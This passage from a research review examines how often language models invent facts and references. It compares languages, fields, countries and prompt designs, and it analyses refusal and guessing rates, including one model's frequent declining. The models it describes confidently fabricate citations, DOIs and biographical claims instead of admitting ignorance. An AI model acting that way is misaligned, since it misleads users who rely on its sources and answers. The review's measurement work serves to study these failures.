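The study did find that models that officially support more languages invented more. EuroLLM supports 35 languages, while Gemma, which had the lowest rates, officially supports only English. The correlation was 0.88, but it rests on a handful of model families and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). The gap between small and large models was also wider among models with broad language support, as one would expect if small models have to divide limited room for facts among more languages. But the families also differ in their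 training text and methods, so the number of languages may not be the cause.

### The same people in nineteen languages

Chataigner and colleagues had six models write biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. Each person has a Wikipedia page in all 19. Another model, Mistral-7B, divided the biographies into single statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for biographies of fewer than ten statements.

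They did this in three ways. First, they wrote the prompt in English and asked for a biography in a language such as Swahili. Second, they wrote the prompt in Swahili. In both cases they translated the biography into English and checked it against the English Wikipedia. Third, they checked the biographies from the Swahili prompts against the Swahili Wikipedia.

| Language group | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Prompt in the language, English Wikipedia | Prompt and Wikipedia in the language |
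|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource (such as Spanish) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource (such as Hindi) | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource (such as Swahili) | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

Scores in all three columns fall as resources decline. The middle column is the closest to what users experience, because people usually prompt in the language they want the answer in, and because the reference is the same for every language. In that column, the score drops by 24 percentage points from English to the low-resource group.

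In the first two columns, the English prompt raised the score of the low-resource group by 9 points and that of the high-resource group by only 1. A model has the same stored facts whether the prompt is in English or Swahili, so part of the deficit in low-resource languages seems to come from facts that the model has stored but fails to retrieve when the request is in that language. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers discarded biographies written in the wrong language, and the two kinds of prompt produced different numbers of these. In Malay and Javanese, the models rarely wrote in the right language.

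The second and third columns show the same biographies checked in different ways. The score fell by 11 points for the high-resource group and by 14 for the medium-resource one. Some of the fall comes from shorter or different Wikipedia pages, and some probably comes from using Mistral-7B in the other language. The checker was imperfect even in English. When Chataigner and colleagues had it check the English Wikipedia pages against themselves, the scores were usually between 90% and 100%.

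The biographies also differed in length, averaging 82 statements in English and 34 in the low-resource group when the prompt was in the same language as the biography. Multiplying these averages by the share of statements that Wikipedia did not support gives about 23 unsupported statements per English biography and 18 per low-resource one. A Swahili reader would encounter fewer doubtful statements, but they would make up more than half of the biography. Islam and colleagues also found more invented content per answer in well-supported languages, so the two studies agree on the amount but not the rate.

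The choice of subjects could explain this disagreement. Most of the 485 people are American or speak English, so the test favours English, which has plenty of text about them. Islam and colleagues let each language's editors determine the subjects, which favours the smaller languages. A study that asked about both local and internationally famous people in every language could separate the effect of the language from the effect of the choice of subjects.

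There are other possible explanations. Chataigner and colleagues included Tamil, Swahili and Javanese, and did not correct the scores for the checker's errors. They also tested models that are now old (Llama 3, Aya-23 and Qwen2), although the models in the 30-language study are of about the same generation and mostly smaller.

### Invention with the answer on the page

MultiWikiQHalluA instead measures whether a model keeps to a text it is given. Each question comes with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer word for word, and the model is supposed to answer from that article, so it can do well without recalling anything. Thoresen and Smart count content that departs from the article, which means a true statement would be an error if the article didn't include it.

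They trained their own detectors by having GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to contain wrong facts, dates or numbers, then training a small language model to mark the altered tokens. The best detector gave these results for the smallest and largest of the five models:

| Share of answers with at least one flagged token | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
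| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The differences are large and in the same direction for all five models. The supplied article contains the answer, so not knowing the fact can't explain them. Either the models read and write Icelandic less well and so depart from the article more often, or the detector makes more mistakes in Icelandic.

Unlike Islam and colleagues, Thoresen and Smart did not correct their rates for the detector's precision and recall. They describe the detectors as well calibrated on correct answers but warn that false alarms may inflate the rates in lower-resource languages. The lowest token-level rate in English was 1%, so the detector can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of sound English tokens. The lowest rate in Icelandic was 15%, so the false-alarm rate there could be as high as about 15%. False alarms at that rate would produce the best model's Icelandic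 score even if the model had never departed from the article. They would not account for Qwen3-0.6B's rate of 36%, so at least the smallest model probably does invent more in Icelandic.

The difference between German and Danish is more reliable because the detector was about equally accurate in both languages, with 89.5% accuracy on planted errors in German and 89.6% in Danish. Every model had a higher hallucination rate in Danish.

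Thoresen and Smart mention a second possible distortion. Models split words from low-resource languages into more tokens, because the software that splits them was trained mostly on other languages. The detector therefore has more tokens to flag in an Icelandic answer, which raises the share of answers with at least one flag, just as a longer answer would. The share of flagged tokens is less affected, since extra tokens increase both the number flagged and the total. It would still rise if names and other details that models tend to get wrong were split into more tokens than ordinary words.

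In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) tested three widely used models and two specialised ones on questions in Burmese and Armenian, which have still less text. They scored each answer on whether it followed logically from a correct text and how close it was to that text in meaning, and added human verification. They call the work preliminary. The questions in the two languages come from different collections, so a difference between the Burmese and Armenian results would mix the effects of language and subject.

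### How detectors mislead outside English

All these studies depend on software to find false statements. In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested such software in English and four South African languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They collected statements from government websites that publish the same information in several languages, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet plant the same error in both versions of a statement. One altered statement gives the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance as two years instead of six months. Native speakers checked a sample of the altered pairs and confirmed that 96.3% contained identical errors.

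Four open models then judged 3,500 statements in each language, half of them false. They detected up to 23.6% fewer of the errors in the South African languages than in English. On average, 21.67% of the false statements were caught in English but missed in the other language. A smaller share of the true statements, 4.73%, were accepted in English but flagged in the other language.

Ralethe and Buys conclude that models are more sceptical in English. One might infer that software undercounts inventions in low-resource languages, so that the true gap is larger than the measured one. But this depends on how many statements are false. In their test it was half, while most of what a model writes in ordinary use is true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements in isiZulu, of which 100 are false. At the average rates above, the detector would miss about 22 false statements that it would have caught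 in English, and it would wrongly flag about 43 true ones that it would have accepted. It would report about 21 more inventions in isiZulu even if the model invented equally often in both languages. The two kinds of mistake cancel when about 18% of the statements are false. Below that level the detector exaggerates invention in the low-resource language, and above it the detector hides some. (This ignores statements on which the detector did better in the South African language, for which the study gives no separate figures.)

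An uncorrected detector could therefore make a gap between languages look too large or too small. Within the same study, it could overstate the gap for an accurate model and understate it for an inaccurate one.

Some kinds of error were much harder to detect than others. Gemma 3, the best of the four detectors, scored 89 for finding wrong numbers in English and an average of 83 in the South African languages, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. For wrong names of people and organisations, its score fell from 84 to 68. A reference consists largely of names, so software that relies on memory to detect invented references might have more trouble outside English.

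The detectors improved considerably when Ralethe and Buys gave them relevant facts. For the model T0++, the share of errors it caught in English but missed in the other languages fell from 24% to 5%. Ralethe and Buys describe this as a best case, because a real system would sometimes retrieve the wrong facts or none. The result still suggests that much of the weakness comes from missing knowledge, and that a detector with a good reference text is more trustworthy than one without. But a reference text does not remove the problem in every language. Islam and colleagues gave their detector one, and it still missed two thirds of the planted errors in Hebrew.

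### Tests that hold the fact fixed

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for the same fact in several languages and accepting only one short answer. A short answer is easier to check than a biography, and the subject is the same in every language.

*Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models label the same 77,973 claims as true or false in 11 languages, including Tamil and Amharic, which the 30-language study had to leave out. The claims come from English collections on general knowledge, climate and science, and Google's software translated them. Accuracy varied with the topic and with how much material about a claim was available on the web.

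True-or-false labels are easy to score, but they measure invention poorly because blind guesses succeed half the time and a model that wrongly accepts a false claim has not made anything up. An unclear Amharic translation can also make a model misunderstand a claim it knows, which would look like ignorance. The researchers assessed the translations with an automatic check on 5% of the collection.

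*ECLeKTic* (2025), by Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, tests models on facts documented in only one language. The researchers chose 100 Wikipedia articles in each of 12 languages, all with no equivalent in the other 11. Annotators confirmed that a person could answer the questions without the article at hand, and that each question concerned something particularly relevant to that language rather than general knowledge. The researchers then asked a model each question in its original language and in the others.

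A model that answers correctly in the original language has learned the fact. If it fails in another language, that is because it cannot use what it learned in one language when answering in another, not because it lacked training text about the fact. The method assumes that a fact missing from the other Wikipedias is also missing from the rest of the training text in those languages, which will sometimes be false, for instance when a newspaper has covered the fact.

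Such a test could distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from a tendency to guess rather than refuse, if researchers record wrong answers and refusals separately for each language. Two languages with the same share of correct answers could have very different guessing rates.

The most recent result from a leading laboratory comes close to this. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in 2026, on the ECLeKTic questions in 12 languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own report on the model, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%. If it answered the remaining 32.7% correctly, it failed on 67.3%, and 18% of those failures were wrong answers.

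This shows that a model can fail most questions in a difficult multilingual test and still invent fairly few answers. The open models in the earlier studies may be a poor guide to how much today's best models invent. But the figures combine all 12 languages, so an overall rate of 18% could mean 18% in every language, or 10% in most and far more in a few. They also don't cover languages outside the 12, which may include Lao.

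### Requests for references in different languages

These studies counted errors in biographies, encyclopedic answers and short facts. None of them asked a model for references, so they offer only slight, indirect evidence on whether the language of a request affects how often a model invents a source.

The effect may be smaller for references than for biographies, because a published article has the same authors and title whatever language the user writes in. When someone asks in Swahili for the main English-language trials of a malaria drug, the correct answer is almost identical to the one for an English request, so the model does not have to translate the references. It still has to find them, and the biographies suggest that this is itself a problem, since an English prompt produced more accurate answers about the same people.

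The effect could also be larger. A model that receives a request in Swahili may try to cite Swahili sources even when the user did not ask for them, and fewer of these exist and fewer still are indexed. The task would then be harder than it was in English. A fair comparison would have to specify the language of the sources as well as the request, and people who read both languages would have to check unindexed references by hand.

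## Whether models invent more references in thinly documented fields

Unlike the multilingual studies, most studies that compare subjects ask models for references. Researchers write the requests in English and vary the topic, so language can't explain the differences they find. Several studies found that models invent more references where the literature is thinner. The size of the effect is uncertain because some studies counted real works as inventions, and nearly all the studies asked for references in a way that discouraged the model from declining.

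### Three disorders within psychiatry

The cleanest comparison within a single field comes from *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depression has an enormous literature and binge eating disorder a moderate one. Researchers have studied body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance, much less. For each disorder, the model wrote a general overview and a review of digital treatments. The researchers looked up all 176 references by hand in several databases, and searched the relevant journal issue before classifying a reference as invented.

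| Invented references | General overview | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The share of references the model invented was nearly five times as high for the two less studied disorders as for depression. Of the real works it cited, 64% of those on depression had no errors in their citation details, compared with 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

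The prompt required at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the last ten years, and did not include an option to give fewer. This was much harder for some topics than for others. Linardon and colleagues note that more than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. In its reviews of digital treatments, GPT-4o gave 30 real references for depression and 13 for each of the other two disorders. It added 11 invented references for binge eating disorder, for a total of 24, but only four for body dysmorphic disorder, for a total of 17. The shorter list might be a partial admission of ignorance, but the model also wrote only about 1,200 of the 2,000 words requested, so it may just have missed both targets.

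The main weakness is that Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the 176 references come from just six reviews. Their significance tests treat every reference as an independent observation, although one invented reference in a review may make another more likely. Repeating the prompts could considerably change individual cells of the table.

### Citation counts as a stand-in for exposure

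Outsiders can't count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training text, so some researchers use citation counts instead, since each citation repeats the reference. If exposure matters, as the bound based on facts seen only once implies, models should reproduce highly cited works best.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 papers, 19 did not exist. For the other 81, Niimi used software to score how closely the model's record matched the real one. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75), so an increase from 10 citations to 100 went with about the same gain in score as an increase from 100 to 1,000. Above about 1,000 citations, the model's records were nearly exact copies and the scores stopped rising.

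This correlation covers errors only in references to real papers, because the 19 invented papers have no real record to compare with. Niimi included the invented papers in a second comparison, which gave 2 points for a correct record, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for an invented one. Records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, and those below it averaged 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so all 19 presumably fell into the lower group and reduced its average. The averages fit groups of 49 and 51 records. Without the 19 zeros, the lower group would have 37 points for 32 records, or 1.16 each, close to the upper group's average. Niimi's data therefore support the claim that GPT-4.1 describes famous papers more faithfully, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it invents more papers in fields where citations are scarce.

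The scores also differed by topic, though each topic had only five records. They were higher for image-processing topics such as diffusion models than for retrieval-augmented generation and LoRA, two techniques used with language models. Niimi attributes this to the topics' popularity, but both techniques are widely cited, so their recency may be a better explanation.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of exposure. A citation in a paywalled journal may never reach the training text, while an uncited report may appear on dozens of web pages. Older papers have had more time to collect both citations and other mentions. When the model chooses the papers, the sample is also biased, because it leaves out real works too obscure for the model to suggest.

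Rao and Callison-Burch avoided the selection problem by choosing 931 real papers themselves and giving the model the title and first author of each. The three models they tested could search the web, but the share of correct details was still 27.7 percentage points lower for papers published in 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But gaps in the search tools must also explain part of the drop. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, before any of the recent AI papers came out, so it could not have memorised them. Its accuracy was still higher for those from 2025 (59.7%) than for those from 2026 (34.6%), probably because the search engine had indexed more pages about the 2025 papers.

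Searching therefore doesn't remove the disadvantage of a thin literature. The model can still find only work that is online and indexed.

### Comparisons between whole fields

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and checked them automatically against three databases. The share that failed the check was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to how much of each field's literature is freely available online. AI researchers post most of their work as preprints, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

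Most of the references that failed the check were probably real. Naser's software gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and accepted only those with at least 80. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong year and an incomplete author list could score below 80. Of the references that failed, 58.3% were near matches with 65 to 79 points. Naser had another model search the web for 75 near matches, and it found 71, about 95%.

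Counting near matches as real reduces the overall rate from 42% to 17%. Naser gives these lower rates for each model but not for each field, so the gap between fields could be much smaller than it looks. If near matches were the same share of failures in every field, the rates would be about 11% in AI and 21% in structural engineering. But if they were 35% of the failures in AI and 65% in structural engineering, the rate would be about 17% in both. Models would then garble engineering references more often without inventing more of them, which would still suggest weaker knowledge of engineering.

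Semantic Scholar, one of the three databases, is strongest in computer science and biomedicine, so a real engineering paper had less chance of a match. The field rates also seem to mix two tasks. Naser reports failure rates of 55.0% when models were asked for seminal papers and 74.1% when they were asked for recent ones. Both are higher than the rate in any field, so the field rates probably also include a task in which the models picked papers from a list of real ones.

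The references that passed the check fit the idea that models know prominent work best. Their median citation count ranged from about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields. Between 77% and 92% of them were open access, compared with about half of all published papers. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers, however, which accounts for part of the difference in citation counts.

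Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, compared 40 subfields of computer science and found an even wider range. The share of invented references, averaged over 13 models, ran from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. Near matches are a much smaller problem in this study. The researchers compared only titles, and they searched Google Scholar and the open web as well as a computer-science database. They then checked 400 of the failed references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid. Only three of the other eight were real works that indexes cover poorly.

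Most of the references counted as invented therefore really were invented, but the rate of invention does not follow the size of a subfield's literature. Artificial intelligence, one of the largest subfields, had a rate of 57.3%, while computational complexity, a much smaller and more theoretical one, had 32.2%. The prompts may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues named an example paper for each subfield and asked for references related to it. In the catch-all category "General Literature", the real paper that models cited most often was a famous one on diffusion models, and the rate was 31.5%. In networking, it was a narrow paper on satellite traffic, and the rate was 73.4%. If the example papers led the models to these topics, the subfield rates partly measure how well known each example was.

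The choice of model mattered at least as much as the subfield. DeepSeek's overall rate was 14% and Hunyuan's was 95%. Even DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) found no clear difference between the natural sciences and the humanities in how often GPT-3.5 invented references. They had the model write introductions on five topics in each area. About 27% of the 55 references in the natural sciences did not exist, compared with 23% of the 47 in the humanities. With so few references, the true rate in the humanities could be some 13 percentage points higher than in the sciences or 21 points lower. The researchers also excluded highly specialised topics, where thin documentation should matter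 most, and took their humanities topics from philosophy and psychology, which both have large literatures.

Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, tested economics prompts based on the topics in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, GPT-4 did only slightly better, and reliability fell as the prompts became more specific. Specific topics usually have fewer papers, so this decline agrees with the results for binge eating disorder, but not with those for body dysmorphic disorder, where GPT-4o invented a smaller share of references in the specialised review. Linardon and colleagues also cite a very small test by McGowan and colleagues in which Google's Bard did better on a specific psychiatric question than on a broad one.

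The economists repeated their test in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Their post *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that at least a third of the model's references were still not real. The model also cited weaker sources, such as the website Investopedia, although the prompt had asked for published papers. A follow-up post, *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), quotes a reader's objection that the study tested only GPT-4o, which the reader considered a poor model. Because the test covers only one field, it can't show whether search helps less where the literature is thin.

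Models have a particularly bad reputation for inventing legal references, and *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, by Misra and Udandarao, mentions rates as high as 88%. A single figure for law doesn't show how much of the problem comes from thin documentation and how much from other unusual features of legal citation. Comparing courts would be a good test, because later decisions cite some courts constantly and others hardly ever, while the form of the citation stays much the same.

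### Invented references in published papers

Another approach is to look for invented references in existing papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

Zhao and colleagues' method handles incomplete indexes better than most. They measured the share of untraceable references up to late 2022 and counted only the increase since then, because an index that lacks many real works in a field also lacked them before ChatGPT existed. Suppose 3% of references in one field were untraceable in 2021 and 3.4% are now, while in a better indexed field the share rose from 1% to 1.4%. Both fields have an excess of 0.4 percentage points, though a simple count would make the first look more than twice as bad. The method works as long as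 authors haven't begun to cite more real works that the index lacks.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science). Social science and computer science had the highest rates.

Computer science is among the best documented fields for a language model, so its high rate doesn't fit the scarcity explanation well. But the audit counts invented references that appear in papers, which requires an author to use a model, the model to invent a reference, and the author to miss it. Across arXiv subfields, the rate rose with the estimated use of AI in writing, with a correlation of 0.44. A well-documented field whose authors use AI constantly can therefore have more invented references than a thinly documented one whose authors rarely use it. The audit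 shows how widespread the problem is, but not whether models invent more references about thinly documented subjects.

### Countries and dead identifiers

Research on a subject can also be thin for particular countries. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, kept the language and subject constant and varied the country. They asked four small or inexpensive models, in English, for articles about how people look for, use and share information in each of ten countries. They requested 20 articles at a time and specified that the articles must be real and have valid DOIs. The models returned 3,451 references.

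The researchers then looked up each DOI in Crossref, a large registry. About half of the DOIs failed for the United Kingdom and South Korea, and more than 80% for India and Bangladesh. Nearly all of the DOIs that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave for Bangladesh failed. The pattern was similar for all five versions of the request, and the gap between the richest and poorest groups of countries ranged from 13 to 30 percentage points.

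A dead DOI does not prove that a work is invented, because a model may cite a real article and get only its DOI wrong. Kim and colleagues did not check the authors, titles or journals. In the psychiatric reviews, 51 of the 135 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to real works were wrong or invalid. The share rose from 27% for depression to 65% for body dysmorphic disorder, so counting bad DOIs would exaggerate invention most for the least studied topic. Of the 33 DOIs attached to invented works, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a check that tests only whether a DOI exists would have missed these inventions.

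Some real articles have no DOI. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of the references in one issue of a Kenyan medical journal lacked one. They also cite Chavarro and colleagues, who report that many journals from low-income countries are missing from global indexes because of obstacles such as registering DOIs with Crossref. A model that has to supply a DOI for such an article can only leave the column empty or make one up. The check also rejected DOIs whose Crossref records lacked essential details, and small publishers may be more likely to file incomplete records.

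To see how large the distortion could be, suppose a model gives 100 references for each of two countries and invents 20 of each 100. It supplies the right DOI for every real article that has one and a nonexistent DOI for every other reference. If 95% of real articles have a DOI in the first country and 55% in the second, the check will reject 24 references for the first country and 56 for the second. This difference is as large as the one in the study, even though the model invents the same number of references for both countries.

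Mugaanyi and colleagues' comparison of the sciences and the humanities shows the same distortion in real data. They found similar shares of non-existent works in both, but 62% of science references and 89% of humanities references had a false or missing DOI match. Humanities scholars cite more books, and their publishers adopted DOIs later. A researcher who checked only DOIs would have concluded that GPT-3.5 invents far more references in the humanities.

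Models also cite dead web addresses more often in some fields than in others. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 168,021 addresses that three models with web search had cited in answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of dead addresses ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Some dead addresses had once led to real pages. In a separate set of answers, the researchers identified these by looking for old copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. For one of OpenAI's research agents, 65% of the dead addresses had an archived copy. For four other OpenAI models, none did, which suggests that those models had made the addresses up.

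Rao and colleagues do not break down the results by field in this way, so the higher rate in theology may reflect neglected websites rather than more invention. Thin documentation is also unlikely to explain their most extreme result. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of addresses were dead in healthcare and medicine, which have a vast literature, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

The size of the gap between countries is unreliable, then, but its direction is probably right. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Moayeri and colleagues that tested 20 models on factual recall rather than references. It found error rates 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America.

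### Requests that leave no room to decline

All of these experiments asked for references in a way that affected how readily a model could decline.

| Study | What the model had to provide | Room to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | A review with at least 20 references | None offered |
| Niimi | Five recent papers, with no explanations | Could leave uncertain details blank |
| Naser | At least eight papers, but only ones it was confident existed | Contradictory |
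| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references | Forbidden, including apologies and empty lists |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 real articles with valid DOIs | None offered |
| Economist Writing Every Day | References to published papers, with author, year and journal | None offered |

Asking for a fixed number of references can lead a model to invent some even when it knows the literature perfectly. If a topic has only 12 papers and the model invents eight more to fill a list of 20, its fabrication rate is 40%. The same request causes no difficulty in a field with thousands of papers.

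Davis and Mahmoud provide the most direct evidence that the prompt matters. They generated 36 academic documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, and varied how strictly the prompt required citations. The systems produced more invalid references when the requirements were stricter. With looser prompts, they more often left claims unsupported than invented sources for them. Davis and Mahmoud favor the task over the topic as the explanation, but an average of nine documents per system is hardly enough to rule out an effect of topic. The two causes can also work together, since a strict requirement should produce the most invalid references in fields with too few papers to satisfy it.

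Naser goes further and concludes that models invent references only because users ask for them, since none of 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request contained a formal citation. But those prompts came with instructions not to cite papers or authors. The result therefore shows only that the models followed instructions, and not what they would have done if the prompts had neither requested nor forbidden citations.

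Xu and colleagues found that asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference to the share that models invented. This is evidence against the idea that models invent references because they run out of papers they know, at least in computer science, where nearly every subfield has far more than 30 papers. It is weaker evidence for topics with only a dozen papers.

Forbidding a model to decline also changes what a study measures. If the model always answers, the guessing rate is 100%, and the fabrication rate equals the share it doesn't know. The range from 28.8% to 80.2% across computer science therefore measures how little the models knew, and it can't show that they were less honest about digital libraries than about linguistics. A few models may have tried to decline anyway. About 9% of the responses did not follow the required format, and Xu and colleagues excluded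 the unreadable ones from their rates, which would have included any refusal written in ordinary prose.

### Which differences hold up

The strongest evidence that models invent more references in thinly documented fields comes from the general overviews in the psychiatric study, where GPT-4o invented 1 of 35 references for depression and 10 of 31 for body dysmorphic disorder. The prompts differed only in the name of the disorder. The researchers checked every reference by hand, so missing index entries can't explain much of the difference. A shortage of papers can't explain it either, because even body dysmorphic disorder has far more than 20. The difference could still be a chance result, since it comes from one run of one model, but other evidence makes that less likely. The economists found lower reliability on more specific topics, and Niimi found that GPT-4.1 described papers less accurately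 when they had fewer citations. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, which usually have a large literature.

The differences between whole fields are harder to interpret. The gap between AI and structural engineering could consist largely of garbled references to real papers. The gaps within computer science consist mostly of invented references, but the choice of example paper is at least as plausible an explanation as the amount of literature. Comparing topics within a field, or individual papers with different numbers of citations, comes closer to measuring what the model could have learned than comparing whole fields does.

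Almost all of this evidence concerns knowledge, and the best hint about the models' readiness to decline is how many references they supplied. Kim and colleagues found that this number varied greatly between models but did not differ significantly between countries. The models listed about as many articles for Bangladesh as for the United States, although far more of the Bangladeshi DOIs failed, so they do not seem to have held back more where they knew less. Models can hold back, however. GPT-5-mini gave Naser only 3,555 references, while eight of the other models gave between 6,800 and 9,000 for the same requests, and it had the lowest failure rate of the ten. Naser does not report whether GPT-5-mini left out more references in structural engineering than in AI.

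## Whether models that do not know are less likely to say so

Researchers can measure how readily models admit ignorance only if they let them decline to answer and count how often they do. Most experiments on references gave models little room to decline. But in the 26-model test, Topaz and colleagues recorded refusals separately, so their results allow a rough estimate of how often the models guessed.

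In one study, researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply the full missing reference. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no work in four indexes, 42.9% named a real paper and 1.7% were refusals. If the models declined only when they did not know the answer, they guessed 97% of the time when they did not know (13,580 of 13,989 responses).

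Models with less knowledge were not more likely to decline. Ministral 3B, the only model that gave no verifiable references, invented a reference in 98.4% of its responses, so it declined at most 1.6% of requests. Only Claude Opus 4.8 (52.1%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (14.9%) declined more than 3%.

### Whether Claude Opus 4.8 declined the right requests

Opus 4.8 invented a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of any model. But it answered only 47.9% of requests, so 21.3% of its answers contained an invented reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented references slightly more often overall but in a smaller share of its answers, because it almost never declined to answer.

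| Per 1,000 responses | Declined | Invented reference | Real paper | Inventions as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 521 | 102 | 377 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 30 | 130 | At least 840 | About 13% |

Of the answers Opus 4.8 gave, 21.3% were invented references. If it had declined requests at random, that rate would have been the same had it answered every request. Its refusals therefore lowered the rate only if it would have invented more than 21.3% of its references when required to answer everything. Topaz and colleagues did not test this, so the figure is unknown. Sonnet 4.5 invented about 13%, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 22.4%, since 77.6% of its responses were verifiable. If Opus 4.8 knows the literature about as well as these two models, its refusals were hardly better than random ones at avoiding invented references, and possibly worse.

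The guessing rate is just as uncertain. If Opus 4.8 knew no real paper for any of the requests it declined, it guessed in 102 of the 623 cases where it lacked an answer, or 16%. If instead it could have named a real paper for 840 of every 1,000 requests, as Sonnet 4.5 did, it lacked an answer to 160 and guessed on 102 of them, or 64%. Repeating the declined requests and insisting on an answer, as Pan and colleagues did for their Refusal Index, would narrow this range.

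The refusals look more sensible if a reference has to be correct in every detail. Opus 4.8 declined on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and models often get such information wrong. Sonnet 4.5 got every field right in only 19.9% of its responses, and Opus 4.6, the best model by this measure, did so in 54.6%. A model as accurate as Opus 4.6 would have to decline almost half of all requests to avoid giving any wrong details. But someone who can find a paper from its title would probably prefer an imperfect reference to none.

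The choice of passages also makes the results harder to interpret. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabricated one they had found in a published paper, so the honest options were to suggest a suitable real paper or to decline. The researchers did not check whether the real papers that models cited supported the passages, so a model could get credit for citing an irrelevant paper. They also do not report refusals separately for these 50 passages, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 declined more often when there was no original to find.

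They also do not break down refusals by field. The passages cover ten biomedical fields, from cardiology to public health, with about seven passages in each, so a comparison between fields would not be very reliable.

### Comparing subjects with AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, is large enough to compare subjects. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

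This instruction may matter a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the biomedical test, the same model invented references in 13.0% of its responses and declined to answer in fewer than 3%, which gives a guessing rate of more than 81%. The two tests also ask for different kinds of answers, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference.

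The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct answers} - \text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Refusals and partly correct answers score zero, and the penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

The test's hallucination rate is slightly lower than the true guessing rate because its denominator includes partly correct answers and refusals to questions the model could have answered. The grading is also lenient towards hedged guesses. If a model says it does not know but suggests two possible names, the response counts as a refusal.

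If *a* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, then wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions, and the index is

$$100 \times [a - h(1-a)].$$

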